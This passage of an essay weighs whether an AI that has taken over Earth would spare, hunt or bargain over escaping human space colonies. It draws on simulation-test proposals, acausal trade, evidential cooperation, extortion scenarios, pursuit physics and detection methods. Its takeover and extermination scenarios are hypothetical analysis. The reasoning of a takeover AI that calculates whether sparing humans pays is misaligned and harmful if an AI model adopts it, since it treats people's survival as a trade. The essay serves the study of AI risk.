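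The danger from the settlers is harder to outweigh. If the AI also expected to own ten trillion stars, the danger assumed in the earlier energy calculation (a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1%) would be an expected loss of 100,000 stars. The reward would have to be about 160 billion stars to make up for that, or 1.6% of what the smallest neighbour owned. Few civilizations would give up that many stars for the safety of one settlement of strangers, though some might do so to avoid a war with an AI they couldn't otherwise trust. An AI hoping for a reward would therefore do better to guard the settlers than to leave them free, unless it expected its future partners to care about the settlers' freedom as well as their survival.

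## Bargains with agents the AI never meets

A neighbour in space could reward the AI only after they met, which might take half a billion years. Some people think the AI could also have reason to spare humans for the sake of agents it will never meet, who might live in another branch of history or too far away for light to travel between them.

### A test that might be real life

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its promises to humans, because they could not punish it for breaking them. But a young AI might be unsure whether anyone else could. Suppose a civilization like ours, somewhere else, built a superintelligence that did share its aims, and then settled many galaxies. That civilization would have the resources to simulate, in great detail, societies on the verge of building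 AI. An AI that took over one of these simulated societies would see the same things as an AI taking over a real one, and the simulators could watch how it treated people.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that humanity, if it manages to align its own AI, simulate unaligned AIs and reward those that spare humans. Matolcsi traces the basic idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. In Matolcsi's version, a simulated AI passes the test if it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm the humans on Earth and will let them live there freely for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets at most a server to run on.

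The AI has to rewrite its code before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real, and any serious attempt to find out counts as failing. An AI that had just taken over the real Earth would face the same choice, without knowing that its world was real. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, so that one planet's worth of matter is as good to it as another. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one of these tests. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets in a test and loses one planet in real life, so sparing Earth pays if

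p × 10 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If p is 50%, mercy gains the AI five planets on average and loses it half a planet. Matolcsi expects p to be high, because a successful civilization could run many simulations for every real planet in our situation.

One commenter pointed out that the AI could run simulations too. After conquering a real universe, it could create huge numbers of young AIs that were free to ignore humans, so any young AI would expect to be one of them. Matolcsi answers that running simulations is easy, but the AI would also have to offer larger prizes than humanity does. Some people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one planet to get one back.

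He is less sure the AI would take any of this seriously. Some people are shrewd about politics and deception but would never give up a real planet for simulators they had never seen, and an AI might think the same way. It might also imagine so many possible simulators, all wanting different things, that it stopped trying to please them.

Ten planets might also be too few. Matolcsi cites a calculation by Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. If sparing people on Earth slowed the AI down, the simulators would have to work out how much it expected to lose and offer more than that. Sparing a distant seed would cause no such delay, so they could offer less.

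In most other ways, the test protects seeds less well than people on Earth. Matolcsi counts large-scale space colonization as an attempt to test the simulation, because the simulators would need to simulate a much bigger world. An AI that wanted to pass would therefore not send out fleets of probes until it had rewritten its code to protect people on Earth, which would give any seeds some extra time. It could then start conquering the universe. As it spread, it would become more confident that its world was real, since few simulators would bother to simulate whole galaxies. The rule in its code would still protect people on Earth, but it wouldn't cover settlers elsewhere, and the AI would reach them when it had almost stopped believing that it was being tested.

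The simulators could make up for this with a bigger prize. If p had fallen to one in a million by the time the AI wanted the settlers' star, a prize of slightly over a million stars would still be enough. That is about a hundred-thousandth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars. The danger from the settlers would require a larger prize. In the earlier example of an AI that expected to own ten trillion stars, the expected loss from this danger was 100,000 stars, so the prize would have to be about 100 billion stars, or one galaxy, for each AI that passed.

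The settlers would be much safer if the AI wrote a rule that protected humans everywhere. It might do so if it guessed that the simulators would want this, since the broader rule would be just as easy to write. However, the AI also has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and it might conclude that it had to send guards to every settlement to pass the simulators' test.

### Payment from another branch of history

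An AI that maximizes its expected number of paperclips would value a million simulations with a prize of ten planets each the same as a single simulation with a prize of ten million planets. It would care only about the total prize and whether receiving it depends on showing mercy. The agents offering the prize may not need to run simulations at all if they can predict in some other way what the AI would do. The arrangement is then an acausal trade, in which agents that never communicate cooperate by each acting on its prediction of how the other reasons.

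According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches that are all equally real. People may succeed in aligning AI in some branches and fail in others. Nothing can pass between the branches, but people who survive in one could work out what kinds of AI might have arisen in the others, and those AIs could work out what the survivors would do.

Suppose humans win in 10% of branches and a paperclip-making AI wins in the other 90%. If the AI always spares Earth, it gives up 90 planets in every 100 branches. The survivors in each of the other ten branches can make this worthwhile by turning slightly more than nine planets into paperclips, as long as they do so only if they predict that the AI will be merciful. The AI would never see these paperclips, but there would be more paperclips in total. An AI that cared only about paperclips in its own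 surroundings would have no reason to make the trade. Instead of another branch, the survivors could also be in a part of our own universe too far away to reach.

Soares is doubtful about these trades, partly because the survivors wouldn't know what to give the AI, which might make paperclips in one branch and giant gold obelisks in another. Matolcsi suggests that the survivors in each branch compensate one kind of AI, chosen at random with odds that match how often each kind takes over. Across all the branches, every kind would then get its share.

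Soares also thinks the survivors would have better uses for their planets than rescuing people in other branches. He guesses that one big universe full of people would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones, so the trade would be a bad one even with no other difficulties. Matolcsi finds this baffling, since many people would happily give up some distant planets to stop an AI from killing their children. Only a few of them would have to give any up. If everyone now alive shared the reachable universe equally, 80 people would own a hundred-millionth of it, and Matolcsi thinks an AI could lose at most about that much from a year's delay.

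Those 80 people might change their minds once they were safe. Wei Dai, who has written a lot about decision theory, argues that nobody today can bind their future self to keep such a promise. He compares it to a child vowing to spend all the money they ever earn on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thinks an adult probably would keep the child's promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of their money. But Wei Dai doubts that this fraction would seem small to people in the far future. A rich person today soon runs out of good ways to spend money, whereas a civilization that could turn every star into something it valued might miss each one it gave away.

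### How many survivors are there?

These trades also require enough branches in which humans survive. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of aligning AI may just be unsure how hard the problem is. If it is too hard for us, we might fail in almost every branch that starts from today. Soares suggests that success might take something like 75 lucky coin flips in a row. The branches with survivors would then have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total weight. Given the earlier count of about 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, survivors who offered the AI everything they owned would be offering only the equivalent of a hundredth of a star.

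Even a hundredth of a star might be enough to persuade the AI to spare a settlement. An Earth-like planet receives less than a billionth of its star's light, so the offer would be worth millions of times the sunlight the settlers used. This is an extreme case of the usual reply to Soares, that an AI giving up very little needs very little in return. But the survivors might have many other doomed people to rescue, and a hundredth of a star would cover little if the AI also wanted compensation for the danger the settlers posed.

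Matolcsi also doubts that survivors are so rare. Quantum chance affects which children are conceived, so over a few decades it can change who works on AI and who governs. He adds that if 75 lucky coin flips couldn't save us, there would be little point in working on AI safety. The survivors could also come from branches that split from ours 50 or 200 years ago, and more of those may have succeeded. Soares accepts that earlier branches would contain more survivors, but points out that those survivors would also have many more failed branches to rescue, with people less and less like them.

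Ryan Greenblatt suggests treating these bargains as insurance. In a large group of civilizations that don't yet know whether they can align AI, each would want to join a pool in which those that succeed spend a thousandth of their resources on rescuing those that fail. If only one in a thousand succeeded, the pool would have a millionth of all the resources its members could reach, or about 400 trillion stars per member if each could reach as many as we can. That would easily cover a planet for every civilization that failed, and a few distant settlements too.

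Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks to join a cancer insurance pool. Healthy people might help him out of charity, but they would not agree to insure him. Greenblatt says that the smoker would have wanted to join at ten, before he started smoking, and that a sensible agent honours deals it would have made then. This depends on whether other civilizations would honour a deal from that early stage, since by the time they can help anyone, they will know that they aren't in humanity's position. Soares also expects that if we can't solve the alignment problem, most civilizations like ours can't either.

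Soares has given up one of his objections. He had thought that distant simulators would waste nearly all their payments on imaginary AIs, because they could imagine vastly more AIs than really take over somewhere. While working out the terms of a bet on the question with Matolcsi, he accepted that the simulators could instead hide near a real alien civilization, wait until it was about to lose control of its AI, and then make that AI an offer. An AI that saw no aliens could not be sure that none were hiding. But Soares thought this sounded a lot like his older idea that aliens might buy humans from the AI.

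All these trades only move resources around. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, described them as a multiplier on humanity's success, because the gains come out of the share of the universe that aligned civilizations control. If no civilization anywhere aligned its AI and cared about people like us, nobody would offer the AI resources to spare the settlers.

### Treating a choice as evidence

The AI might spare humans even if nobody was checking what it did. Imagine two AIs with identical code, each deciding whether to help or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both help. Since they run the same code, they will make the same choice. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that they should therefore help each other under several theories of rational choice. One is evidential decision theory,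 in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality in 1983.

The idea named in that title extends the reasoning to agents the AI never meets. A very large universe would contain many agents that think much as the AI does but have different goals. If the AI gives up a little for other agents' goals, that is evidence that similar agents are giving up a little for its goals. The AI's choice does not cause theirs, but the AI would rather learn that they cooperate.

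*Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* contrasts evidential cooperation with ordinary acausal trade, where each side usually wants to verify that the other is cooperating. To cooperate evidentially, the AI would only have to believe that agents like itself were deciding whether to help strangers, and that some of them could produce things it wanted. It would not have to find a civilization that wanted the settlers alive and predict what that civilization would offer in return.

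How much weight the AI should give to strangers depends on how closely their choices match its own. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, works this out in a simple model of humanity and other civilizations. Suppose we value a benefit to a random civilization at a fraction f of the same benefit to our own goals, just because its goals partly overlap with ours. Let a be how strongly our choices correlate with those of agents who share our goals, and b how strongly they correlate with those of agents who don't. After taking the correlations into account, we should value a benefit to a random civilization at

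f + (1 − f) × b/a

times the same benefit to our own goals. Finnveden guesses that f is about 18% and b/a is about a third for civilizations of evolved beings, while calling his numbers terrible. With these figures, the weight we give to a random civilization rises from 0.18 to about 0.45.

A paperclip-making AI would share almost no goals with anyone except other paperclip-makers, so f would be close to zero and nearly all the weight would come from b/a. If b/a was also a third, the AI would care about strangers' goals a third as much as its own. It would then hardly mind letting a few settlers use some sunlight if many distant civilizations wanted such people to live, though the danger from the settlers might still deter it.

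The main objection is that b/a may be very small. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. His argument is mainly about humans and early AIs, but he thinks evidential cooperation probably gives little guidance to advanced superintelligences either. If he is right, a paperclip-maker that takes the settlers' star mostly gets evidence that other paperclip-makers are also taking stars, which is a good outcome by its values.

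Whether such cooperation helps the settlers also depends on which distant agents the AI resembles. Finnveden finds the case for cooperation weaker between evolved beings and distant misaligned AIs than among evolved beings, and leaves such AIs out of his estimate. An AI's choice may mostly be evidence about what other AIs choose, and few of them would care about people. These AIs could cooperate successfully by making things the others value, such as paperclips or obelisks, and the settlers would get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, did some of the work on evidential cooperation, but the subject is not currently one of its priorities, according to its *Overview*.

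### What the payment would cover

Even if somebody did reward the AI, the reward might not be for how it treated seeds. In Matolcsi's rough scheme, a simulated AI would get the full ten planets for leaving the people on Earth alone, reduced in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over. He would give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds in a pleasant virtual world, or to one that permanently left some human population alive and free.

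Under these terms, an AI that had already spared Earth would gain almost nothing by also sparing a seed. If the simulators reduced the prize at the same rate for each settler it killed, the AI would lose about a millionth of a planet by destroying a colony of 1,000 people. A seed would be worth most to the AI if it had killed everyone on Earth, because a free colony might then be the only human population left, and leaving it alone could earn the AI two planets. Even then, the AI could try to earn the same amount by capturing the settlers and uploading them.

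The AI would also have to guess how much freedom its benefactors wanted settlers to have. It could be fairly confident that a human civilization would prefer it not to kill anyone. It would be much less sure that the civilization wanted a distant colony to be free to build a superintelligence. The civilization might consider that dangerous and prefer to reward the AI for posting guards to prevent it.

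Agents the AI never meets could also offer it something in exchange for harming humans. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions that someone might get an AI to kill people, or do something worse to them, as part of a threat. If a distant civilization cared enough about humans to trade for their safety, someone else might try to extort it by arranging for humans to suffer unless it gave in. But Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would care about killing such a powerless group.

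The usual answer is that sensible agents ignore threats, because giving in to one invites more. Soares argues that a superintelligence would ignore them too, which is partly why Matolcsi designed his test to avoid making any. He wants even the AIs that fail the test to be better off than if nobody had created them. Another commenter warned him not to promise to run the test, since trades of this kind could turn out to be really scary. Matolcsi agreed that nobody should commit to specific actions until people understand how to deal with blackmail. Seeds would be less convenient hostages than the billions of people the AI would already have on Earth, because it would have to catch the seeds first.

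## Could the AI catch or find the seeds?

The AI can attack an escaped seed only if it can reach the seed, and one that left before the takeover may already be light-years away. To catch it, the AI needs a craft fast enough to make up the head start and needs to know where to send that craft.

### Making up the head start

Suppose a seed leaves at speed v₁, and the AI launches a faster pursuer at speed v₂ after a delay of d years. If we measure speeds as fractions of the speed of light, the seed reaches a star L light-years away in L/v₁ years. The pursuer takes L/v₂ years but starts d years late, so it arrives first if

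L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

At shorter distances the seed is still ahead. The two draw level when their distance from home, in light-years, is

v₁ × v₂ × d / (v₂ − v₁)

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses the first formula to work out how long a group should wait for faster ships before setting off, but the formula applies equally well to a chase. If a seed travels at 10% of the speed of light and a pursuer leaves 50 years later at 50%, the seed is 5 light-years away when the pursuer starts, and the gap shrinks by 0.4 light-years every year. The pursuer catches up after 12.5 years of travel, which is 62.5 years after the seed left, at a distance of 6.25 light-years from their starting point.

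If the seed was going to Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light-years away, it landed before the pursuer set off, and the settlers have about 15 years there before the pursuer arrives. If it was going to a star 20 light-years away, the pursuer gets there 110 years before the seed. The AI could wait until 160 years after the seed's launch and still arrive first. An AI that ignored seeds in its busy early years would therefore have plenty of time to decide to pursue the distant ones.

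A faster pursuer helps little against a slow seed. Even at the speed of light, it could not catch the seed in this example within the first 5.6 light-years. A faster seed gets much farther before it can be caught. With the same 50-year delay, a pursuer at 99% of the speed of light catches up with a seed travelling at half the speed of light after about 50 light-years, and with one travelling at 90% after about 500.

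Olson's example of probes at 50% and 51% of the speed of light showed that a small difference in speed matters more over intergalactic distances than any plausible head start, so a seed going to another galaxy has to be fast. By the formula above, the faster probes would make up a head start of 1,000 years after 25,500 light-years, about a quarter of the way across the Milky Way. Over 20 light-years, though, they would gain only nine months, so a seed going to a nearby star can rely on leaving early.

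### Passing, hitting and waiting

Catching up with a seed would not damage it. The pursuer in the example would pass the seed at about 42% of the speed of light, or 126,000 kilometres per second. It would not need a warhead, because a collision at that speed would release about as much energy as 2,000 tonnes of TNT for each gram of the pursuer, but hitting something so small would be hard.

Suppose the AI knows the seed's direction to within a millionth of a radian, or about a fifth of an arcsecond. By the time the pursuer draws level, the seed could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of about 60 million kilometres. If a small scout could spot the seed from a million kilometres away, about 3,500 scouts flying side by side would cover the circle. Each scout would pass the seed only eight seconds after spotting it, which is probably too little time to steer into it. But the AI could send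 a second wave a month behind the first. Once the first wave had reported the seed's position, a scout in the second would need to move sideways at only about 400 metres per second to hit it. If each scout weighed a kilogram, launching both waves would take about as much energy as launching the single one-tonne probe described earlier.

The seed could try to dodge by changing its sideways speed. A change of one kilometre per second would take little fuel for a craft that also has to brake from 30,000 kilometres per second, and would move it about 300 million kilometres off course in ten years. The AI would then need about 140,000 scouts in each wave. An AI still running on human power stations might be unable to launch that many, but the launch would take only a hundred-thousandth of a second of the Sun's output.

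If the AI knows where the seed is going, it doesn't need to find it in flight. Its pursuer can overtake the seed, stop at the destination and wait for it. In the 20-light-year example, the pursuer would have 110 years to build whatever it needed from local material. But it would have to slow down, which is one of the most difficult parts of an interstellar journey.

### Why the pursuers would be faster

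Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) examines how a civilization could send replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. In their main design, the part that lands and copies itself weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a tree. Their upper limit for this part is 500 tonnes, based on a cautious design from 1980.

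A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, does the accelerating, so a probe carries fuel only for braking. The mass it must have at launch is

landing mass × e^(artanh(v) / u)

where v is the probe's speed and u measures how effective its engine is, both as fractions of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg take u to be about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.084 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. To land 30 grams, they choose a 35-tonne fission probe at 50% of the speed of light, a 15-tonne fusion probe at 80% or a 5-kilogram antimatter probe at 99%.

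A seed carrying people and a factory would be closer to their upper limit. With fusion brakes, the equation gives these launch masses:

| Speed (share of light speed) | To land 30 grams | To land 500 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 kg | 1,600 tonnes |
| 50% | 20 kg | 340,000 tonnes |
| 80% | 14 tonnes | 230 million tonnes |

A heavy seed would probably have to travel more slowly than a light pursuer with the same engine. If the pursuer only had to hit the seed, it would not need to slow down on arrival.

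Uploaded minds could reduce the difference. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could in principle store the brain connections of everyone in Britain, along with roughly all the world's data. A seed of uploads could then be as light as the AI's own probes. But the seed would need machines as advanced as the AI's to turn a few grams into a settlement, and people may not have them before the takeover.

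Dust also limits speed. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit harder than that, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy to be confident that one arrives. At the two lower speeds, two probes per galaxy are enough. There is much more dust between the stars than between the galaxies, and they suspect that launching the probes directly from the Sun may not be feasible.

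Thin gas in space would also heat a craft. Sandberg calculates that at 87% of the speed of light, the gas would deliver about 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of the craft, more than 30 times the power of sunlight near Earth. A cube one metre wide would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, but a long, thin probe could go faster. These hazards favour the pursuers, because the AI can send narrow probes and accept losing most of them, while a ship full of people has to be wide and survive the trip.

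### Who wins an open race

In the simplest race Sandberg considers, two groups start from the same place at the same time and try to claim as much of the universe as possible. Each turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest as energy to launch them. If no energy is wasted, the probes travel at

speed = √(1 − f²)

as a fraction of the speed of light. A group that makes half of its resources into probes can launch them at 87% of the speed of light, and one that uses only a tenth can reach 99.5%. The richer group can copy everything the poorer one does, sending probes of the same mass to the same places, and use what it has left to make its own faster. The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes, but if the richer group finds out, it can do the same. The richer group therefore wins as long as each can see what the other is doing.

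After a takeover the AI would have far more resources than the seeds, because it would have the Solar System and they would have only what they were carrying. It might reach a distant seed sooner if it spent a few decades building up industry than if it launched immediately. In another of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources travels directly to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light and arrives in 240 years. A second group can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so the direct trip would take it 361 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can launch a much faster probe and arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years.

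If both sides' probes already travel as fast as dust and engineering allow, the richer side loses its advantage. A seed at that speed would keep its lead for good, but few seeds could travel that fast. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that no vehicle would reach even 10% of the speed of light for about 150 years if the record speed kept rising at its historical rate. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny sails to the nearest stars at 20% of the speed of light, has been discontinued. AI could speed up this work considerably, but an AI that took over would also have the results.

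The other way to beat a richer rival is to surprise it. People planning an ordinary interstellar mission face what *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) calls an incentive trap. If they leave now, a faster ship may overtake them, so they might do better to wait. But Sandberg points out that if everyone waits until technology stops improving, the richer group wins, so the weaker one may prefer to launch early and in secret. The case for launching early is even stronger for seeds, because the AI may take over while people wait for a better engine.

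*Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) discusses groups that flee from pursuers in space. They think the most likely options are to leave at a significant fraction of the speed of light, or to expand everywhere and claim as many resources as possible. Claiming resources helps only if the pursuers can't take them back, and Sandberg assumes they can't in his own races. A newly launched seed has claimed nothing, so its best chance is to keep going.

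### Could a seed get away for good?

The "Escape" proposal described at the beginning relies on the accelerating expansion of the universe. Nothing that leaves Earth now can ever reach places beyond a certain distance, called the reachability horizon. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts this distance at 16.5 billion light-years, while Sandberg puts it at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15.4 billion light-years.

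A slow seed can't get nearly that far. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting craft almost to a stop relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that a craft launched at half the speed of light would get no farther than 1.24 billion parsecs, or about 4 billion light-years, however long it travelled. If it stopped every billion years to refuel and speed up again, it could reach 2.31 billion parsecs. A pursuer travelling at close to the speed of light could easily cover either distance. The horizon shrinks over time, but a seed that coasted for 4 billion light-years would need a head start of more than 20 billion years to put its destination beyond the reach of light from Earth.

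A short head start would let a seed escape only if it travelled extremely close to the speed of light. A seed that left 50 years before a light-speed pursuer would have to end up within 50 light-years of the farthest point that light could reach. That requires travelling at about 99.9999997% of the speed of light the whole way, speeding up again whenever it slowed. A craft that only coasted would have to start even faster, with roughly 300 million times its energy at rest. Sandberg notes that drag from the microwave background (the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang) becomes significant above about 100 million times the rest energy.

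A seed would have a slightly better chance if the AI's craft could travel no faster than the seed. Ord estimates that three galaxies become unreachable with each year of delay. At that rate, a seed with a 50-year head start, travelling at almost the speed of light, could choose from about 150 galaxies that an equally fast pursuer would never reach. These are the farthest of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, and the journey would take more than 300 billion years.

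The AI might have less control over such distant places than its ability to reach them suggests. According to Olson, very fast probes will never be able to send a message back to the Milky Way from seven out of eight of the galaxies they eventually reach. Machines there could no longer consult the AI at home, but this would not make settlers safe, since the machines could still carry out their original instructions.

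There may also be no horizon. Its existence depends on the standard assumption that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. If dark energy weakened enough for the expansion to stop accelerating, Ord explains, there would be no finite limit on how many galaxies a craft could reach. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying, and one of the models they test favours a future in which the universe may eventually collapse. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (November 2026) reported that the final results of another major galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a collapse as a remote possibility. Cosmologists have not settled whether dark energy is constant, so a seed could not safely count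 on the horizon.

### Following the trail

The AI could learn about a seed most easily from evidence on Earth. To send the 1,600-tonne craft in the table at 10% of the speed of light, a perfectly efficient launcher would need about as much energy as humanity uses in 14 months. Nobody could do this in secret. A one-kilogram seed would need only what a large power station produces in about five days, which would be much easier to hide. But its builders would still leave designs, orders and messages on computers that the AI would control after the takeover. The AI could also question any survivors. The builders might destroy the records, but they would have to do it before they knew whether a takeover was coming.

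A launch might also be detectable from far away. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) summarizes Robert Zubrin's early work on detecting starship engines. He found that an engine's gamma rays would probably be undetectable, but its visible light might be detectable from hundreds of light-years away and its low-frequency radio emissions from thousands. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) adds that a ship powered by nuclear explosions might give off flashes of X-rays.

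However, the AI would have to be watching at the right time. Most of the light from a launch near Earth would pass any telescopes in the Solar System within hours, and the AI could never catch up with that light afterward. If the seed had finished accelerating before the takeover, the AI would have to rely on whatever human instruments had happened to record. If the seed left during the takeover, the AI would probably observe the launch directly.

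Pushing the seed with a laser would avoid a bright exhaust, but some of the light might miss the sail and give the launch away. Vidal and colleagues note that a beam that exactly fitted the sail would not leak. They also point out that craft may be visible only while they speed up, slow down or turn. While the seed coasted, the best clue would be its path, since a fast object whose path begins at one star and ends at another is very unlikely to be natural. An AI that saw even a short part of the path could work out where the seed came from and where it was going.

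Higher speeds create other clues. Garcia-Escartin and Chamorro-Posada (2012), in *Scouting the spectrum for interstellar travellers*, propose looking for the distinctive way light reflects off very fast ships. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) describes how such ships would scatter the microwave background. Both effects would be slight at 10% of the speed of light, but a seed that travelled slowly enough to hide would be easier to catch once the AI had found it.

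A seed is most at risk when it slows down. To brake, a rocket has to point its exhaust towards the star where the AI's machines may be waiting, and at very high speeds the craft's motion makes the exhaust look brighter from there. A magnetic sail needs no fuel, because it slows the craft by pushing against the thin gas between the stars. But according to Vidal and colleagues, Zubrin concluded that radio waves from a magnetic sail would be the most detectable radiation a starship could give off.

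### Searching blind

If the AI knew only that a seed had left Earth at up to 10% of the speed of light, then after 50 years it would have to search a sphere 5 light-years in radius. Its best clue would be waste heat. A ship that used one megawatt to keep its crew alive would have to radiate all of it. At 5 light-years, a telescope with a collecting area of one square kilometre would receive about one photon from the ship every five minutes, mixed in with light from everything else in the sky. An AI that could use the material of a whole planetary system could build a telescope with a million times the collecting area, which would receive thousands of photons a second. A dormant seed that used only one watt would be about a million times fainter, and might go undetected even by that telescope.

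The AI could send scouts to search at closer range. From a million kilometres away, a scout with a lens of one square centimetre would collect hundreds of photons a second from the megawatt ship. The AI would need about 14 million billion such scouts to cover every direction at a distance of 6.25 light-years. If each weighed a kilogram and travelled at half the speed of light, launching them all would use about six days of the Sun's output. The search would be worthwhile even for one ship, because the patient AI described earlier expected to lose ten years of sunlight to a single seed.

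To see the one-watt seed equally well, a scout would have to pass within 1,000 kilometres of it. The AI would then need a million times as many scouts, which would take about 16,000 years of sunlight to launch. Under the same assumptions, the search would no longer be worthwhile. Staying dormant could therefore protect a seed in flight much better than travelling fast, which favours frozen embryos or stored minds over a living crew. However, a better sensor or a good guess about the seed's direction could greatly reduce the number of scouts needed.

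The AI might wait for seeds at their destinations instead of searching the space between the stars. Only about a hundred stars lie within 20 light-years of the Sun, and it could send a probe to each. If the probes overtook a seed, they would be there when it started to brake, and the AI could catch it even if it had stayed hidden during the journey.

A seed could settle somewhere less obvious, such as a planet that has drifted away from its star. Vidal and colleagues mention that heat from such a planet's core could supply energy for a long time. The AI would find the planet much harder to check than a star, partly because it might not know the planet was there. But the seed's builders would have to know about it, and the AI would have their astronomical records. Settlers could also hide by delaying any activity visible from far away, as Ord suggests an expanding civilization could do. But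 they would have to stay small, and would probably remain weak for longer.

### Would many small seeds do better?

Sending many seeds looks like an obvious improvement. If the AI had a 99% chance of catching each one, and these chances were independent, then at least one out of 100 would get away with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 500 seeds, the probability would be over 99%. Small seeds are also cheaper to launch, and people could add empty decoys that the AI would have to chase as well.

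The seeds' chances of escape would not be independent, because the same launcher might send them all and the same file might list their destinations. If the AI had a 90% chance of finding the list and catching everything on it, the chance that at least one seed escaped could not exceed 10%, however many were launched. Each launch would also give somebody another opportunity to notice, and finding one seed would give the AI a reason to look for the rest. The seeds also should not travel close together. *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) notes that large numbers of tightly clustered craft could give off a detectable excess of infrared light.

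The builders could make the list less useful by letting each seed choose its own destination at random after launch. A seed travelling at 10% of the speed of light could turn about six degrees if it carried an eighth more mass as fusion fuel. If nobody saw it turn, the AI would need about 35 trillion scouts instead of 3,500 to be sure of finding it in flight. But only a few dozen stars within 100 light-years would lie within six degrees of its original course, so the AI could still send a probe to each.

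People could try to make a search impractical by scattering seeds among a very large number of stars, but even that might not be enough. Armstrong and Sandberg expect replicating probes to reach nearly every star in a galaxy within two or three generations of copying. An AI that wanted the stars for their energy would send such probes anyway, and could program them to look for seeds with little extra effort. Scattering the seeds widely would protect them better against an AI that had no other use for the stars, since it would have to visit each one just to look for people.

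## Could a settled seed become a threat or defend itself?

A seed that lands before the AI's machines reach its star has escaped only for now. The AI has reason to fear the settlers if they could grow dangerous, but settlers strong enough to endanger it could probably also defend themselves. Their safety therefore depends on whether they grow fast enough to defend themselves before the AI arrives.

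### Growing from one megawatt

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how early events could fix the long-term future, describes how a small craft might carry an artificial general intelligence and nanoscale general-purpose robots to a new star, where they could build an industrial base from local material. A seed that left before such robots existed would need a heavier factory and would probably grow more slowly.

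Suppose a settlement starts with one megawatt of power and doubles it every five years. It would match humanity's present energy use after about 121 years (24 doublings) and use all the light of a Sun-like star after about 342 years (68 doublings). At 121 years it would still use almost none of its star's light, and it would reach a quarter only ten years before using all of it.

A technologically mature civilization might do this much faster. Sandberg cites an estimate of about 40 years to put a new system's resources to use, which would mean doubling roughly every seven months from the same start. A settlement that had to wait for children to grow up would be far slower. In *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on interstellar deterrence, Korhonen (2013) imagines 5,000 survivors of an attack repopulating a planet. At 1% growth a year, they would need about 1,400 years to reach seven billion. Korhonen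 gives a little more than 700 years, which would actually require 2% growth.

The slow, harmless kind of settlement may not be able to survive. In the discussion of *Space settlement and the time of perils*, one commenter doubts that people could live on another planet for long without technology at least as good as ours. If so, even a colony of farmers might need engineers, and so might not be safe for an AI to ignore.

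An AI that already held the Solar System would start with the whole output of a star, which the settlers hoped to reach after 342 years. Its exponential growth couldn't last long, because it would have to travel to other stars for more energy. But if it spread at half the speed of light for 342 years, it could reach any settlement within about 170 light-years. That region would contain about 80,000 stars, using Sandberg's figure of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year.

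The settlers' head start therefore helps them little unless they double their power quickly. In the earlier example, the seed reached Alpha Centauri about 15 years before its pursuer. If the settlers started with one megawatt and doubled their power every five years, they would have eight megawatts when the pursuer arrived. To be using all of their star's light by then, they would have to double their power about every two and a half months.

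### Would it need its own superintelligence?

Settlers could build weapons without a superintelligence. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield he gives for all the world's nuclear weapons. At 99% of the speed of light, the energy is equivalent to about 131 billion tonnes. One such object could devastate a civilization living on a single planet.

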